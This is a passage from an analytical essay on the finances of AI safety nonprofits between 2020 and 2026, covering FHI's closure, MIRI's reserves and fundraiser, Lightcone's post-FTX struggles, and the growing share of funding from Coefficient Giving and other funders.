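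In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

FHI was short of money in its early years, when it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Later, it had money it could not use. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, reports that a large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant remained unspent. The faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and then stopped it altogether.

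Sandberg says that grant was £13.3 million, or roughly $17 million. The $13.4 million figure probably has the wrong currency sign, since Sandberg's figure fits better with EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, which puts Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI at over $20 million by July 2022. SFF had given FHI less than $250,000.

The freeze did particular damage because FHI relied on short contracts. It hired people for two or three years and offered extensions to only about 30% of them. This let it take chances on unusual researchers, but it had to keep hiring to replace those who left. FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, and once it could not hire, each departure made it smaller.

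Even routine spending was slow. One FHI administrator counted the 308 emails it took to get a small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Sandberg mostly blames the faculty's rules and slow decisions, but he also thinks FHI put too little effort into university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of Oxford. He warns that his history is biased and incomplete. Oxford's own statement does little to balance it, because the university gave no reason for the closure. It called the closure a "difficult decision", thanked the researchers and said it expected others at Oxford to continue work in the field. The freeze evidently did not cover every Oxford centre with similar interests, since GPI took on two new philosophers in 2021.

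Runway is a poor guide to survival when someone else controls the spending. CHAI had the longest runway in 2021, but it belonged to a university and needed its cooperation to spend the money. Donors could pay for some of FHI's needs from outside Oxford, for example by funding BERI to hire assistants, but BERI could not renew an Oxford contract.

GovAI had been FHI's largest team, and Sandberg writes that it left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. The move also allowed its founder, Allan Dafoe, to take a job at Google DeepMind. GovAI's $3.5 million was much less than Open Philanthropy had given FHI, but GovAI could use the money to hire people.

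## 2022 to 2026: spending reserves and returning to donors

Larks published the last review in December 2021. The reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work", and Larks could not tell how many people they helped. Many forum readers voted for them, but readers also voted for posts that had taken far less effort. Some donors later told Larks that the reviews had influenced them, but generally did not say by how much. Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, offered to pay for reviews of 2022 and 2023, but none appeared.

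Anyone who wants the same figures now has to piece them together from fundraising appeals, audited accounts, tax returns and funders' lists of grants. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* gives figures from the 2024 tax return of METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do. METR took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million, but tax returns leave out the next year's budget. Appeals contain budgets, but charities mostly write appeals when they need money, so the groups with the best recent figures are probably poorer than average.

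### MIRI's shrinking reserves

MIRI funded itself mainly from savings after 2021, when it had about $30 million. The table uses MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), which cover 2023 and 2024, and MIRI's own figures for its 2022 spending and for 2025. The figures for gifts come from tax returns, as reported in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The table counts net assets as reserves.

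| Year | Spending | Gifts and grants | Reserves at end of year | Runway at next year's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.4 million | $1.6 million | $23.8 million | 3.4 years |
| 2023 | $7.1 million | $1.2 million | $19.7 million | 3.0 years |
| 2024 | $6.5 million | $0.6 million | $15.2 million | 2.1 years |
| 2025 (forecast before the fundraiser) | $7.1 million | – | $10 million | 1.25 years |

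MIRI's spending was lowest in 2022, when it had cut back its research and was still working out a new strategy. As it changed direction, its research costs fell from $5.1 million in 2023 to $3.2 million in 2024, while its outreach costs rose from $0.9 million to $1.8 million.

MIRI kept most of its reserves in stocks and bonds, and its investments earned about $1.5 million in 2023 and $1.4 million in 2024. The 2024 gain was more than twice what donors gave that year. MIRI had planned a fundraiser for the end of 2024 but called it off because it still had just over two years of reserves, thanks partly to the rising market. It spent only $22,430 on fundraising that year.

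When MIRI cancelled the fundraiser, it expected its 2024 spending to be $5.6 million. The audited total was $6.48 million, about $880,000 more. MIRI did not explain the difference, but AI Impacts, whose money it administers, probably accounts for most of it. The changes in MIRI's restricted funds imply that AI Impacts spent about $560,000 during the year. If the forecast excluded that spending, it was only about $320,000 too low.

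The accounts also show that exactly $2.5 million of time-restricted money, the cryptocurrency investor's yearly allowance, became available to spend in 2024, leaving $6.1 million still restricted at the end of the year. The auditors' note on liquidity excludes all restricted money and lists $8.7 million as available for 2025, not much more than a year's spending. This probably understates the available money, because the rest of the investor's gift was due to become available in 2025.

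### The 2025 fundraiser and the gifts that followed

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking the $6 million it needed to reach its two-year reserve target. It budgeted $8 million for 2026: $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for running the organisation (the parts sum to slightly more than the total because of rounding). Spending could exceed $10 million if MIRI hired faster and took on more large projects.

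MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, 57% of the target. About 350 people gave $1.8 million of this, and SFF matched the first $1.6 million. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money. The average gift was about $5,100, roughly twice the average in MIRI's summer 2015 fundraiser. MIRI thought a fall in cryptocurrency prices might have reduced donations.

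The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that Tallinn pledged to match outside donations up to a limit, and that applicants who chose to receive their money this way got a boost in the evaluation. MIRI would receive the full $1.6 million only if other people gave as much. Each extra dollar donated brought in a second one until MIRI reached the limit, which was not the case with Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. MIRI nearly fell short, as donors had given only $515,000 by Christmas Eve and nearly a third of all donations came on 31 December.

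(MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were both among the twelve evaluators in that SFF round. They sat on its main panel, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. A separate panel recommended the other $1.56 million.)

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete MIRI's $6 million fundraising goal, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The fundraiser and the two later gifts came to $16.3 million. With the $10 million MIRI already expected to have, the total is about $26 million, which would last 3.3 years at its 2026 budget of $8 million, or 2.6 years at $10 million a year. MIRI wrote that its reserves had "roughly tripled", which is a little more than the increase from $10 million to $26 million. If MIRI spends $8 million in 2026 and receives nothing else, it will end the year with about $18 million, enough for another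 2.3 years at the same rate.

Moskovitz gave 61% of the new money, and he, Tallinn and the anonymous donor together gave 89%. MIRI relied heavily on these three people, but it had already reached its two-year target without the $10 million gift, which gave it room to grow.

The appeal also drew a complaint about how little MIRI discloses. One reader wanted a list of its outputs and spending over several years, and thought secrecy might suit large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI publishes some outputs and budgets but wants the freedom to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. The employee wrote that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

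The reader objected that other charities with changeable plans still explain which projects worked. The employee then named MIRI's earlier mathematical research and its 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as successes, and described the large research push that ended around 2021 as a good bet that produced essentially nothing. MIRI tends to decide whether a project is worth doing and then look for the money, rather than divide up a fixed budget.

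The reader had a point. MIRI's accounts detail salaries, rent and travel, and they separate research from outreach, but a donor cannot use them to find out what the failed research cost or whether the book was worth its price. The employee was also right that some donors do not need this information. Within weeks, one anonymous person had given more than the fundraiser's 350 donors combined, although large donors may also learn things in private.

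### FTX and Lightcone

Lightcone had no such reserves. In 2022 its two large funders were Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had started to give away money on a large scale. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists $4.5 million over two years from Open Philanthropy in September 2022. Many people had begun to see FTX as the second major funder the field needed, but it went bankrupt that November after its leaders misused customers' money.

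FTX's bankruptcy ended its gifts and put past ones in doubt. According to a news report that Longterm Wiki reproduces, FTX's new managers tried to recover $4.9 million from Lightcone and its parent charity at the time, the Center for Applied Rationality. The claim covered a $2 million grant from March 2022 and 14 later payments. Lightcone had already spent or committed the money and was renovating a Berkeley hotel as a conference venue called Lighthaven. By early 2023 it had run out of cash, and it stayed in debt until about the third quarter. Lightcone asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined. The runway formula does not account for the risk that a court may demand back a grant a charity has already spent.

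Open Philanthropy grants became harder to get at the same time. Just after FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy wrote that it still expected to spend billions of dollars on long-term risks over the coming decades but would raise its standard for grants. It later stopped funding Lightcone's work other than LessWrong. Good Ventures also decided to withdraw from several areas, which Open Philanthropy estimated made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. Even a cut that small for a large foundation can remove most of a small charity's income.

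Lightcone Infrastructure says the Open Philanthropy staff who evaluated it still think its work is probably very cost-effective, but cannot recommend grants to it because of their funders' political and reputational concerns. One of those staff members has publicly praised LessWrong's record. Lightcone therefore turned to individual donors.

Lightcone's 2024 fundraiser sought $3 million, partly to cover a $1 million mortgage interest payment it had put off because of the disruption FTX caused. It raised just over $2 million, and a late interest payment was still due in 2025. In 2025, Lighthaven cost $3.6 million to run and earned $3.2 million from clients, while Lightcone's other projects needed $1.7 million more than they earned. Including the late interest, Lightcone needed $3.1 million from donors and received almost exactly that amount.

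Lightcone began its next fundraiser, in December 2025, with less than a month of runway. It needed $2 million for 2026 and hoped for $3 million. Its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, expected to close the organisation and sell Lighthaven if it could not raise at least $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows donations of $1,457,155, about $57,000 above that minimum, though the total may omit gifts made in other ways.

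Lightcone needed the $2 million on top of what clients paid for the venue. Its full costs were above $5 million, so its survival depended on bookings as well as donations. In 2025 about $1.2 million of the venue's income came from one client, the research training programme MATS, which was about to move to its own space. MATS has received grants from Open Philanthropy since 2019, so some of Open Philanthropy's money may have reached Lightcone as rent even after its grants to Lightcone stopped.

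In 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors hire evaluators and share the cost of projects they both like. Lightcone planned to distribute about $20 million in the first round and to hold a new round every three months. It charges donors a 3% fee, with discounts for the largest donors. Four rounds of $20 million would bring in up to $2.4 million a year before costs, slightly more than Lightcone needed from donors in 2026. If the platform grows as planned, Lightcone could depend much less on an annual appeal, but its income would then depend on how much a few wealthy donors give through the platform.

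### Forethought, FAR.AI and CHAI

Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for AI systems far more capable than people, also encountered a difference of opinion between a grantmaker and its main donor. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) put its 2026 budget at $4.1 million, or $5.1 million if it expanded from about 13 full-time staff to 16. It had enough money to cover the smaller budget until mid-December 2026. It wanted $2.4 million to continue until June 2027, or $3.9 million with the expansion.

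Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had evaluated Forethought and was recommending it to other donors. But Forethought (2025) disclosed that Good Ventures had judged Forethought a poor fit for its current preferences, and Forethought's director did not know why. SFF recommended $103,000, enough to cover about nine days of the smaller budget. The outcome of the appeal is unclear. Forethought's *Donate* still refers readers to the 2025 plans and gives no total, so there is no public figure for how long its money will last beyond December 2026.

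By contrast, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that works on making AI systems more trustworthy, secured more than $30 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its backers for 2025. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists a single three-year grant of $28.7 million from Open Philanthropy, equal to about 95% of $30 million.

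There are no good public figures for CHAI after 2021. Its last known large grant, a five-year award from Open Philanthropy, ended in January 2026, and CHAI does not appear in SFF's 2025 list. If CHAI spent $1.75 million a year, as it planned for 2022, the $11 million it held at the end of 2021 would last until early 2028. If it spent $2.4 million a year, the amount the grant provided, the money would run out in the second half of 2026.

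### Coefficient Giving's share

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it wanted to work with donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, so Good Ventures still provided up to four-fifths of the total.

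Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding then grew faster than it had predicted. In its March 2026 letter, it warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, since it might focus more on creating new organisations that could use the money later. By spring Coefficient Giving (2026) was planning to give about $1 billion to AI safety and the prevention of biological catastrophes combined. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) then forecast more than $1 billion for AI alone, up from $351 million in 2025 and $168 million in 2024. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

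Some of these sums cover several years of work. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and it recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Redwood Research, which was not seeking donations in 2021, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient now encourages groups it trusts to propose larger budgets, including more for computing power and salaries.

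The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a mid-year survey of the main funders, gives the best estimate of Coefficient's share. Many of its figures are guesses, and I have combined the smaller funders into one rounded figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
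| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Others | about $30 million | about $50 million |
| Coefficient's share | about 72% | about 56% |

Using Coefficient's own total of $351 million for 2025 lowers its share that year to about 69%. The forecast fall in its share in 2026 is much less certain because it depends on two large guesses. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, had moved about $177 million in the first half of the year, and the estimate doubles that. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million of grants, but its programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. If both gave half the amounts forecast in the bulletin, Coefficient's share would be about two-thirds.

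The Center for Emerging Risk Research, which backed CLR in 2020, is now called Macroscopic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

The bulletin counts some money twice when one funder gives through another, and it leaves out governments, companies' own safety teams and most direct gifts. The omission of direct gifts matters for Moskovitz, whose money now reaches charities by several routes. He gave $10 million to MIRI in his own name and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, while Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other donors matched it. A charity can therefore receive nothing from Coefficient and still depend on Moskovitz for much of its runway.
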